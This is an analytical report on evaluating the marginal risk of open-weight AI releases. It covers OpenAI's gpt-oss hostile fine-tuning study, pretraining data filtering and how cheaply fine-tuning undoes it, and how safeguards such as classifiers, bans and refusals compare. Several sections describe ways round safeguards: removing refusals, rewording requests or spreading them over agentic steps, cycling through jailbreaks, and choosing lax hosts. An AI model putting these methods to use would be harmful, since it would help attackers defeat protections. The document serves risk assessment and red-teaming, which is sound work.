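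On one test, which asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The final version beat OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a browser, and less to the specialist training. The final version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

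The results relative to the other models varied by test. OpenAI had already judged o3, a closed model, to be below High.

| Test | Expert score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge (obscure practical knowledge) | 80% | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
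| Gryphon Free Response (stages of a biological threat) | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly higher |

The one-point lead over o3 is fragile, because OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first on the same test. The model card reports results for the release version of gpt-oss, whereas the paper used a slightly earlier one.

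TroubleshootingBench provides the best evidence that gpt-oss added to what the Chinese models could already do. Biologists wrote its 52 protocols from their own laboratory work and changed any they had adapted from publications, so a model could not answer from memory. Gpt-oss scored significantly higher than they did even before hostile fine-tuning, but all the models scored below the expert benchmark.

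SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points above the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The testers used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek's model, to provide the browsing. OpenAI acknowledges that this made the comparison less certain.

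Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. OpenAI added them to its own tests partway through, and concluded that they had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly move the frontier. Competitors' new models therefore strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss while the study was under way. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise this reliance on a changing baseline, and on internal standards without outside oversight. A study of marginal risk cannot avoid such a baseline, because the available substitutes change, but its finding applies to a particular date. OpenAI itself warns that a series of small increases could still lead to a dangerous level.

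### What OpenAI measured in cybersecurity

The cyber tests can't show whether gpt-oss was more dangerous than the Chinese models, because they compared it only with o3. On professional-level hacking puzzles, extra training raised gpt-oss's score slightly, but within the margin of error. OpenAI reports that the final version scored 3 percentage points below o3, counting a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts.

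Every model scored 0 per cent when attacking five simulated networks unaided. The paper implies that some models succeeded with hints, while the model card states that none did. Either way, the unaided test was too hard to show any difference between the models. If W and S both score zero, an evaluator can conclude that neither is yet reliable at the task, but not that they will still be equally useful after attackers improve them. The result also dates quickly. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete UK AISI's simulated network attack, though that was a different test.

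Most failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools or abandoning promising approaches. The original gpt-oss never refused a task in these tests, so removing its refusals could not raise its score. Browsing didn't help much either, since the fine-tuned model did not try to use the browser in 74 per cent of attempts.

An attacker could also get more out of the model by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as

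P(success within *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller α means that the model tends to repeat its failures, so each extra attempt helps less. Fitting this curve to the professional puzzles, they calculate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of them. Someone looking for flaws in downloaded code could afford that many, but someone attacking a live network would risk discovery. A similar curve for each Chinese model would have shown whether a cheaper or more varied model could make up for a lower score on a single attempt.

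### Only gpt-oss received hostile fine-tuning

The comparison's largest weakness is that OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model for harm. The testers used special prompts to get around the Chinese models' refusals where necessary, but did not give those models the same tools. Wallace and colleagues say this underestimates the Chinese models' worst case.

The effect on the result depends on how far the testers fell short of each model's maximum. Let *w* and *s* be the highest scores an attacker could get from W and S, and let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which the study underestimated them. Then

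measured gap = (*w* − *a*) − (*s* − *b*) = (*w* − *s*) + (*b* − *a*)

Suppose the measured gap is 4 points in favour of W. If the testers missed 1 point of W's ability and 6 points of S's, the true gap is 4 − (6 − 1) = −1, so S is slightly more capable. These shortfalls are invented, but unequal testing effort can reverse a small lead.

OpenAI put far more work into gpt-oss, so *b* was probably larger than *a*. If so, the measured gap is an upper bound on gpt-oss's worst-case advantage, apart from random error, and hostile fine-tuning of the Chinese models could only have made it smaller. The unequal effort therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the release added little to the biological abilities already available, at least for the abilities these tests measured.

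The upper bound would fail if OpenAI had underestimated gpt-oss's potential by much more than it underestimated the other models'. Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have fallen short, including small, incomplete training sets and simple tools. They also did not try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. It would be surprising if these omissions mattered more than the other models' complete lack of hostile training, but the study can't rule it out.

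The claim that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model is unsupported, because it rests on comparing one model's worst case with something closer to the ordinary case of three others. SecureBio's gap of 3 to 5 points likewise doesn't show that DeepSeek R1-0528 was less dangerous than gpt-oss in an expert attacker's hands. The lead on TroubleshootingBench is better supported for the models as released, because gpt-oss also led there before hostile fine-tuning. That lead might have disappeared if an attacker had trained a Chinese model on similar problems.

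Wallace and colleagues also compared the released version of gpt-oss, without browsing, to the released Chinese models. On most of the biology tests, at least one Chinese model scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss. This comparison is more even, but different Chinese models matched gpt-oss on different tests, and OpenAI notes that no open model consistently beat the others. An attacker would have to use several models or know which to choose for each step.

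Picking the best of three rivals on each test also favours the rivals slightly. If all three had the same true score and each measured score had a standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be, on average, about 2.5 points too high. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best rival on one set of questions and comparing it with W on another.

### What equal elicitation requires

Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Comparing worst cases requires a comparable effort on both models. A prompt or training method that suits W may work badly on S, so identical settings can be unfair. A fairer rule is to give each model the same budget of money and expert time, let evaluators adapt the method to it, and report its scores at every stage.

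The fine-tuning budget should match what the attacker could spend. A large model costs more to fine-tune than a small one, so the same budget may buy much less training for S. The comparison should reflect that difference if the attacker faces the same constraint.

Fine-tuning every rival could be expensive, and OpenAI says that it lacked the capacity to do so. But an evaluator who wants to know only whether W adds much to what attackers already have can proceed in stages:

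1. Fine-tune W and compare it with S as released, with the same tools.
2. If W's advantage is clearly below the equivalence margin, stop. Further work on S would normally reduce the advantage.
3. If the advantage might exceed the margin, fine-tune S as well and repeat the comparison.

An evaluator who wants to claim that the two models carry the same risk can't stop at the second step, because S might be much more dangerous once somebody trains it. The evaluator also can't stop there when a government has already withheld W and wants to know whether the restriction achieves anything, because testing only W's worst case would exaggerate how much the restriction denies attackers.

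Giving every model a browser would have been an easy way to improve this study. Browsing accounted for a good part of gpt-oss's gains in biology, but the Chinese models ran without it except when SecureBio tested DeepSeek through Perplexity.

The small gain from cyber training also shouldn't be assumed to hold for other models. GLM-5.3's gains from post-training alone show that a model's score on release can be a poor guide to what further training could achieve, although Z.ai may have spent far more on it than OpenAI's assumed attacker could.

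### Whether the study showed equivalence

OpenAI did not publish an equivalence margin before the comparison, so the study could not establish equivalence. Gryphon Free Response showed no clear difference between gpt-oss and the Chinese models, SecureBio's tests showed a small average difference from one of them, and TroubleshootingBench showed a statistically significant difference. OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss "does not significantly advance" the frontier is a judgement about how much these differences matter.

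Some of the tests also have too few questions to measure small differences between models precisely. SecureBio's text-only virology test has 101. If two models each answered about 40 per cent correctly in a single attempt, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference would be about plus or minus 11 points. Averaging four independent tests of that size would halve this to just under 6 points. A measured gap of 4 points could then reflect anything from a 2-point deficit to a 10-point advantage. This is a rough guide, because comparing the models question by question could narrow the interval, but it suggests that the study could barely have ruled out a 10-point advantage and could not have ruled out a 5-point one.

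The paper labels the error bars for its cyber tests 95 per cent intervals, but calculates them from the 5th and 95th percentiles, which enclose 90 per cent. They also come from resampling attempts at the same puzzles, so they reflect how much the model varies between attempts but not how much the score would change with different puzzles.

SecureBio's average could also hide larger differences between particular skills, as CAISI's single scores do in cybersecurity. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives newer scores for closed American models on three tests with the same names as SecureBio's, though the versions may differ. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of Muse Spark all average between 53 and 55 per cent across the three tests, which cover molecular biology, virology and human pathogens. But Gemini scores almost 9 points higher than the standard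 Muse Spark on pathogens and more than 6 points lower on molecular biology.

Most of the biology tests are harmless, imperfect proxies for parts of a harmful task. One outside reviewer recommended a calculation that would better reflect an attacker's real options, which include using a closed model until it refuses and then switching to gpt-oss. OpenAI declined, arguing that closed models rarely refuse harmless questions, so the tests would show little about how much an open model helps when a closed one refuses. That objection is fair for these tests, but the combined effect of closed and open models remains unmeasured.

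Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models with equal scores may still differ in how often they hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts, and in how easy they are to fine-tune and run. The study did not compare the Chinese models on any of these. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b, without browsing, gave wrong answers to 78 per cent of the questions on one factual test, compared with 75 per cent for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. A difference in hallucination rates could matter more to novices than a few points on a biology benchmark, because novices are less able than experts to spot such errors.

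Even if gpt-oss contained no more biological knowledge than DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, its release could still have made that knowledge available to attackers who couldn't run those larger models. OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip, while the other two are several times larger.

### What evaluators have done since

OpenAI later revised *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for the ICLR machine-learning conference. The 2026 version concludes that the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss "is limited". This claim about harm is more direct than the original abstract's, but it rests on the same kind of comparison and still needs a stated limit.

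METR's review, published in October 2025, improved the original study but also shows the limits of outside scrutiny. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent, for example by adding training data on protocol errors. But the reviewers worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and their recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. Their remit did not include deciding whether OpenAI should release the weights.

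Few developers seem to have repeated the design. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identified gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model with reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release, and found no standard procedure for such tests. Özcan and colleagues write that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Neither account covers the Chinese models released in autumn 2026, so a Chinese developer may have published such a study since.

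Later work has improved parts of the design. The Beam trial, for example, compared two models by their effect on human participants. Meta's model card for its open-weight *Muse Glimmer 30B*, released in August 2026, rates chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Such a rating helps assess absolute risk, but comparing Muse Glimmer with a Chinese substitute would require scores for both models after similar fine-tuning.

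DeepSeek's release policy now requires extra analysis when a model equals or beats the strongest open model in a dangerous field. This is close to OpenAI's question about marginal risk. If DeepSeek published that analysis, with results for its own model and its rivals after equal effort to elicit their capabilities, that would remedy the main flaw in the gpt-oss study.

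## Compare what was filtered out of the training data

OpenAI's testers fine-tuned gpt-oss on specialist biology data, but they did not repeat its pretraining with the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out. Such filtering could make two models with similar general scores differ in how much they help an attacker. Whether it does depends on how much material the developer removed and how easily an attacker can put it back.

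### How filtering differs from refusal training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. Refusal training later teaches the model to decline certain requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights, so an attacker who trains the refusals away can use it. Filtering removes documents from the collection before pretraining, so the model never learns what was in them. An attacker then has to supply that knowledge as well as remove the refusals.

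This can only help when the harm depends on knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) suggests that filtering works for precise scientific facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. A fraudster who wants a convincing email doesn't need any fact that a filter could remove, so filtering is unlikely to make W and S differ for that attacker.

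### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, published the most thorough test of filtering in August 2025. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design, but some learned from the full data and others from data without biology that might help someone make a weapon. The filtering pipeline has two stages:

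1. A blocklist of technical terms, which another language model compiled from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed this way.
2. A small classifier, which reads the remaining documents and rejects those it rates as too likely to be hazardous.

The classifier used 0.83 per cent as much computing power as training the model. The strongest filter did not use the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged, 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. Many were probably harmless, since the blocklist includes "pathogen", a word that often appears in ordinary medical writing. In the last stage of training, a weaker version used the classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged, and so removed about 5 per cent of documents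 instead of 9.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge close to bioweapons work but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Models trained on the filtered data scored no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

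The filtered models resisted attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the kind of papers the filter had removed. That was more than ten times as long as models with protections added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those later protections, but it did not teach the filtered models any of the missing biology.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a ten-thousand-step attack costs only about $50 in computing time if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that text to be the main obstacle. They note that WMDP's documents and questions cost over $200,000 to produce and that genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how good an attacker's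 collection would have to be.

The filter failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit-breaking, a later training step that disrupts how a model processes harmful topics, prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with information supplied in the prompt.

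How much this failure matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper with a search engine may gain little from a model that repeats its contents. A novice might gain much more if the model could explain the paper and adapt its method to the equipment at hand. The experiment can't show whether this is so, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract.

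### Why halving gpt-oss's biology data had little effect

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology than o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. But after training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss's biology scores were "not off trend".

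The most likely reason is that removing half of the documents is not enough. If a fact appears in five documents and the developer discards each with a probability of one half, the chance that at least one copy survives is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. If the developer discards each with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent. A model may need more than one copy of a fact to learn it, but the example illustrates why halving a dataset can leave most of its knowledge in place.

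*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models of 800 million parameters trained on data filtered to remove virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. When only half of the training data had topic labels, the filter missed the unlabelled hazardous text. The resulting model predicted text in the filtered subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 per cent of its training, so the filtering had only slightly reduced its ability in those subjects.

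A model can still learn a filtered subject from the small amounts left in its training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

The two experiments also tested different things. WMDP-Bio mostly asks for facts, and a model can only guess at facts that were missing from its training data. OpenAI's tests included finding errors in laboratory protocols, which a capable model might partly do by reasoning from general biology and chemistry. Gpt-oss is far larger than the Deep Ignorance models and had extensive training in reasoning, so it may have been better at inferring the missing information.

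The gpt-oss comparison also lacks a proper control. O'Brien and colleagues trained the same model with and without the hazardous documents, while gpt-oss and o4-mini differ in many other ways. If gpt-oss would otherwise have been better at biology than o4-mini, the filtering could have lowered its scores undetected. And if o4-mini's data had also passed through the GPT-4o filters, the comparison tests only the halving, not the filters. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains in safety, but suggest that an attacker may not gain much quickly either by training gpt-oss on more biology. Both conclusions follow if the model already knew most of what the missing half contained.

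### Filtering in larger models

Evidence from 2026 suggests that filtering has more effect as models grow, although the models tested were small. Rathi and Radford filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. At the largest size, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. The model trained without medical tokens only matched an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power.

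Roland and colleagues found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters, though they trained only one model of each type at the largest sizes. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models also learn the details of each subject, and the filter removes those details.

It is less clear how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to undo the effect. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. The model trained on data with individual tokens removed needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after pretraining. The model trained on data with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as many. Deep Ignorance also removed whole documents and found an advantage of more than ten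 times, but it used a different subject, model size and method of comparison. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every filtered model has a tenfold advantage.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting them to be worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone.

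Roland and colleagues tried storing each sensitive subject in its own small module, which a developer can remove after training. The method removed knowledge about as well as filtering, and better when half the data had no labels. A developer could give trusted users the complete model and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. In principle, the developer could then withhold one dangerous ability instead of a whole model, but nobody has shown that the method works at the size of Mythos or Kimi K3.

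*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* leaves open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. Larger models may also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless documents that pass the filter. Gpt-oss is the only model near the frontier whose developer has reported a comparison of this kind, and the result was discouraging.

### Filtering in models of proteins

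Some specialised models learn from biological sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers often rely on filtering the training data. Maiwald and colleagues give the examples of Evo 2, whose data leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, whose data leaves out many viral proteins.

To test this safeguard, the researchers trained protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at modelling viral proteins and had almost no effect on other proteins. For non-viral proteins, the researchers showed, as an equivalence test requires, that the change in prediction error was smaller than a stated margin.

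Filtering clearly reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's ability to predict the effects of mutations only for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. It made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. An average over all viruses could therefore suggest that a filter protects against a particular pathogen when it does not. Broader filtering helped only modestly. In a 650-million-parameter model, removing 42 times as many sequences made the effect on viral proteins about 1.6 times as large.

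Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The sequences are mostly public, so an attacker would avoid the cost of getting data, which O'Brien and colleagues hoped would protect language models. Maiwald and colleagues caution that being good at modelling viral proteins is not the same as being able to cause harm.

Their results also complicate comparisons between models of different sizes. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting viral mutations. A large filtered model can therefore contain more knowledge of a hazardous subject than a small unfiltered one, so an evaluator can't conclude that W is less dangerous than S just because only W's developer filtered the training data.

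### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mention filtering for harmful content, but none says precisely what it removed, how much, how or with what effect. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss is unusually informative because it names the filter, gives a rough figure for the reduction and reports a disappointing result.

Other developers disclose much less about filtering out dangerous knowledge. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says that Google filtered out certain personal information and other sensitive data to protect privacy. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Beam's developer removed personal data and sexual material but left filters for specific harms for later. Neither measure would make a model worse at virology or hacking.

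The filters that Chinese developers describe are mainly for quality. DeepSeek removed machine-generated and templated web pages and prioritized scientific papers, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai used a classifier to find useful knowledge in web pages that its other filters rated as mediocre. It had already tried to improve its coverage of rarely mentioned facts in the previous generation, described in *GLM-4.5* (2025). A search for rare knowledge could easily bring in hazardous knowledge too, unless Z.ai removed it separately. Developers may filter out hazardous material without reporting it, so these descriptions don't establish that they left it in.

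Moonshot may have filtered its training data more than its rivals did. Colville reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber data from a recent model's training data, but doesn't say how much. This is the clearest claim of hazard filtering by a Chinese developer. The model scored only slightly below Mythos 5, which could mean that the filter missed a lot, but could also mean that general programming skill is enough for much of the benchmark.

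Filtering also removes training data when developers need ever more of it, as *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) notes. The paper cites anecdotal evidence that developers with larger computing budgets do better with looser filters. It is about low-quality text, but a developer short of good scientific writing would have the same reason to keep papers on virology.

### How to judge a filter without seeing the data

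An outsider can look for signs of filtering in the model's behaviour, such as a gap between its hazardous knowledge and its knowledge of neighbouring harmless topics. In an invented example, W scores 82 per cent on general biology and 70 per cent on hazardous virology, while S scores 80 and 45. W drops by 12 points and S by 35, so S scores 23 points lower on hazardous virology than it would if its drop matched W's. The evaluator has to remove refusals before comparing scores, or a model that can answer but refuses will appear to lack the knowledge, as the released gpt-oss did on one biology test.

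Even a large gap has several possible explanations. Supplying the answer in the prompt and fine-tuning the model can help to separate them:

| Reason for the low hazardous score | With the relevant text in the prompt | After training on unrelated text | After training on hazardous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training after pretraining suppressed the knowledge | May stay low | Often recovers | Recovers quickly |
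| The developer filtered the data | Rises | Stays low | Recovers slowly |
| The model lacks a skill, such as planning | May stay low | Stays low | Depends on the skill |

The first two rows follow the pattern in Deep Ignorance, so the evidence for them comes mainly from one subject and one model size. The evaluator should also include questions that can't be answered just by copying from the supplied text, to test whether the model can use knowledge it has only just read.

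Testing S and W with and without web search shows whether the filter would hinder an attacker who has an internet connection. If S trails W only without search, the filter makes little difference to that attacker. If S still trails with search, the missing knowledge may be hard to find online, or S may not know what to search for. Both models need the same search tool, which the Chinese models in OpenAI's study mostly lacked.

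The most useful measurement is how much training is needed to close the gap, because it estimates what an attacker would have to do. Nobody outside Moonshot has an unfiltered Kimi K3 to use as the target, so an evaluator could instead fine-tune S until its hazardous score is as high as W's, and report the tokens, money and expert time this took.

Computing costs alone will rarely make that figure large. The cost of training on a fixed amount of text is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the $50 attack on a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $725 on a 100-billion-parameter model. A larger filtered model may also need more text, as Maiwald and colleagues found with proteins. Training the 100-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text would still cost about $7,000, which a criminal group could afford. The evaluator should therefore focus mainly on whether the attacker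 could obtain the text.

Filtering is probably a weaker barrier in cybersecurity than in biology, because a model can learn to write exploits by practicing on automatically graded tasks, without training on hazardous documents.

### Whether Kimi K3 inherited a gap from Claude

A model could also lack dangerous knowledge because it was trained on another model's answers, which left that knowledge out. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but scored only 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 76 per cent for the leading US models. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude models. If so, those answers would have contained little about advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests, and Kimi K3 would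 have copied Claude's general skills without its ability to write exploits.

Some experimental evidence supports the mechanism. Rathi and Radford cite work by Lee and colleagues, who trained new models from scratch on the outputs of models that had unlearned a subject. The new models ended up much like ones trained only on harmless data, but they had at most 500 million parameters and no other source of knowledge. Kimi K3 was presumably pretrained on a large part of the internet, including a great deal about software security. Distillation might have added less hacking skill than general skill, but it would not have erased what the model already knew.

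The timing also limits how much Moonshot could have taken from Fable 5, the model Kratsios named. Fable 5 was public for three days in June 2026 and again from 1 July, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Earlier Claude models were available for longer, so the hypothesis is more plausible if it includes them.

The Decoder argues that the British and American test results support its explanation, because the testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards and so measured abilities that nobody could have distilled through the public interface. This explains how a distilled model could have the gap, but it is not evidence that Moonshot distilled anything, because switching off the safeguards would raise the US models' scores wherever Kimi K3's training data came from.

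A model can show this kind of gap without having copied a model with blocked outputs. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 scored only 2 points below Mythos Preview on science questions but 19 points below it on ExploitBench. Most strong models do well on the science questions, so those scores can't differ much, while ExploitBench is hard enough to separate them. Kimi K3 may simply be a somewhat weaker model, which would show most on the hardest tests.

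Kimi K3 may also have had too little post-training. Z.ai's improvement with GLM-5.3 is evidence that this can cause a low exploit score. Deliberate filtering is also possible, given what Moonshot reportedly did with a later model, but there is no direct evidence that it filtered Kimi K3's data. Refusals are an unlikely cause, because The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploits without objecting.

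A better test would compare Kimi K3 with an American model of equal programming ability, on security tasks that Anthropic's classifiers block and on equally difficult ones that they allow. Under the distillation hypothesis, Kimi K3 would fall behind mainly on the blocked tasks. A general weakness would put it behind on both kinds, and a lack of practice at hacking might do the same. Deliberate filtering could produce the same pattern as distillation if Moonshot removed the topics that Anthropic's classifiers block, so distinguishing the two would require training records or evidence from Anthropic's accounts.

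For an attacker, how long the gap lasts matters more than what caused it. If a few days of training on exploits would bring Kimi K3 close to W, the gap offers little protection. If the gap persisted, Anthropic's classifiers would be limiting what people can do with a foreign model as well as with Claude. Giving more users unfiltered access to W could then help the next Chinese model catch up.

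## Compare the safeguards as shipped and the ways each model fails

The classifiers that block hacking requests to Claude are one of several protections around a closed model. An evaluator comparing the withheld model, W, with the substitute, S, has to find out which protections an attacker would meet when using each one, then test those protections as shipped. Two models with equal abilities can differ in how readily they help someone who wants to do harm, and in how much they harm people who use them honestly.

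### Which protections each form of access includes

Anthropic describes four layers around Fable 5: classifiers, access controls, safety training and "offline monitoring", which means looking for misuse after it has happened. The host of a closed model can also change these protections or withdraw the model. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately gets only the safety training:

| Layer | Closed model | Open-weight model on a host | Self-hosted copy |
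|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Yes, unless the host runs a modified version | Yes, until someone removes them |
| Classifiers | Usually | If the host runs them | Only if the user runs them |
| Monitoring | Yes | Depends on the host | No |
| Identity checks | For some users or functions | Depends on the host | No |
| Account bans | Yes | Yes, but other hosts may accept the user | No |
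| Compulsory updates | Yes | At the host's discretion | No |
| Withdrawal | Yes | From that host only | No |

The middle column is the hardest to fill in, because several companies may host the same open-weight model. If four of them screen requests for exploits, an attacker only has to find a fifth that doesn't. The evaluator should therefore test the least careful host that the attacker could find and afford.

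Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had more protection as a hosted service than it has as a download. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. KrASIA adds that Z.ai at first limited the most sensitive cyber functions to selected partners and verified users. Only the training is part of the weights that Z.ai published about two weeks later. The security firm Irregular tested the published version with 13 multi-stage attacks, and Help Net Security reports that the model refused none of them.

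Bans and identity checks matter because they limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt to get a harmful answer from a closed model has a 5 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance of making the host ban the account. Otherwise nothing happens and the attacker tries again. The chance of success before a ban is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 20 per cent

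With ten accounts the chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Someone with a downloaded model that also complies 5 per cent of the time needs no accounts, and reaches 90 per cent after about 45 attempts, which a short program could automate. A test that measured only refusal rates would score the two models as equally safe. The closed model's advantage depends on how hard it is to open ten accounts, and identity checks make that harder.

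### What GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, with very different results for different kinds of request:

| Test | What the model received | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber questions | 30 single questions, such as how to build a payload or evade defences | Refused most |
| Exploit development | 10 ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages each | Refused none |
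| Sensitive biology | Single questions | Answered more often than the US models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

GLM-5.2 might therefore refuse to explain an attack and then carry it out when the request looks like an engineering task. One likely reason is how the requests are worded. Many hacking tasks have legitimate uses, so CAISI wrote its 30 questions to have a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. An ExploitBench task contains a vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it, which a security researcher might also receive. A model that has learned to refuse requests with signs of bad intent would find few in such a task, and an attacker can leave them out too.

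The format of a request could also affect whether a model refuses it. A single question contains the whole request, but in an agentic task, where the model uses tools over many steps, each step may be as ordinary as reading a file or running a program. If refusal training consisted mainly of single questions, the model might not refuse a harmful request spread over a debugging session of 200 messages.

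CAISI changed the wording and the format together, so its results can't show which mattered more. An evaluator could separate them with two more tests. One would give the model an exploit task along with a stated plan to rob a bank, and the other would ask single technical questions in neutral language. If the model refused the first and answered the second, wording would be the main reason. Attackers could then avoid most refusals without special skill, and the refusals would mainly stop people who state their criminal intent.

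Ten tasks is also a small sample. If GLM-5.2 refused 26 per cent of such tasks in general, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of accepting all ten. Other results make a refusal rate that high less likely for open-weight models as a group. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations, and Irregular found the same with GLM-5.3. In OpenAI's study of its own American open-weight model, gpt-oss, the model didn't refuse any of the hacking tasks either. A model may accept such tasks partly because they look like authorised exercises, but an attacker can make a real attack look like one too.

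CAISI also tried 30 public jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model's safeguards fail, and reported the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the malicious cyber questions, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI was right to measure detail, because a vague answer doesn't help an attacker much.

But an attacker who fails with one jailbreak can try another. If each of the 30 worked on an independent random 5 per cent of requests, the best single jailbreak would look weak, but an attacker who tried them all would succeed on about 79 per cent of requests (1 − 0.95³⁰). An evaluator who wants to know what a patient attacker could get should report how many requests at least one jailbreak works on, and how useful the best answer is.

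### How much of the gap comes from the classifiers

In these safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with the system-level safeguards the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added protection, as a self-hosting user would, and warns that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results. This is a fair comparison for an attacker choosing between a Claude subscription and a private copy of GLM-5.2. It doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models to refuse less than American developers train theirs to, because part of the gap comes from the American classifiers.

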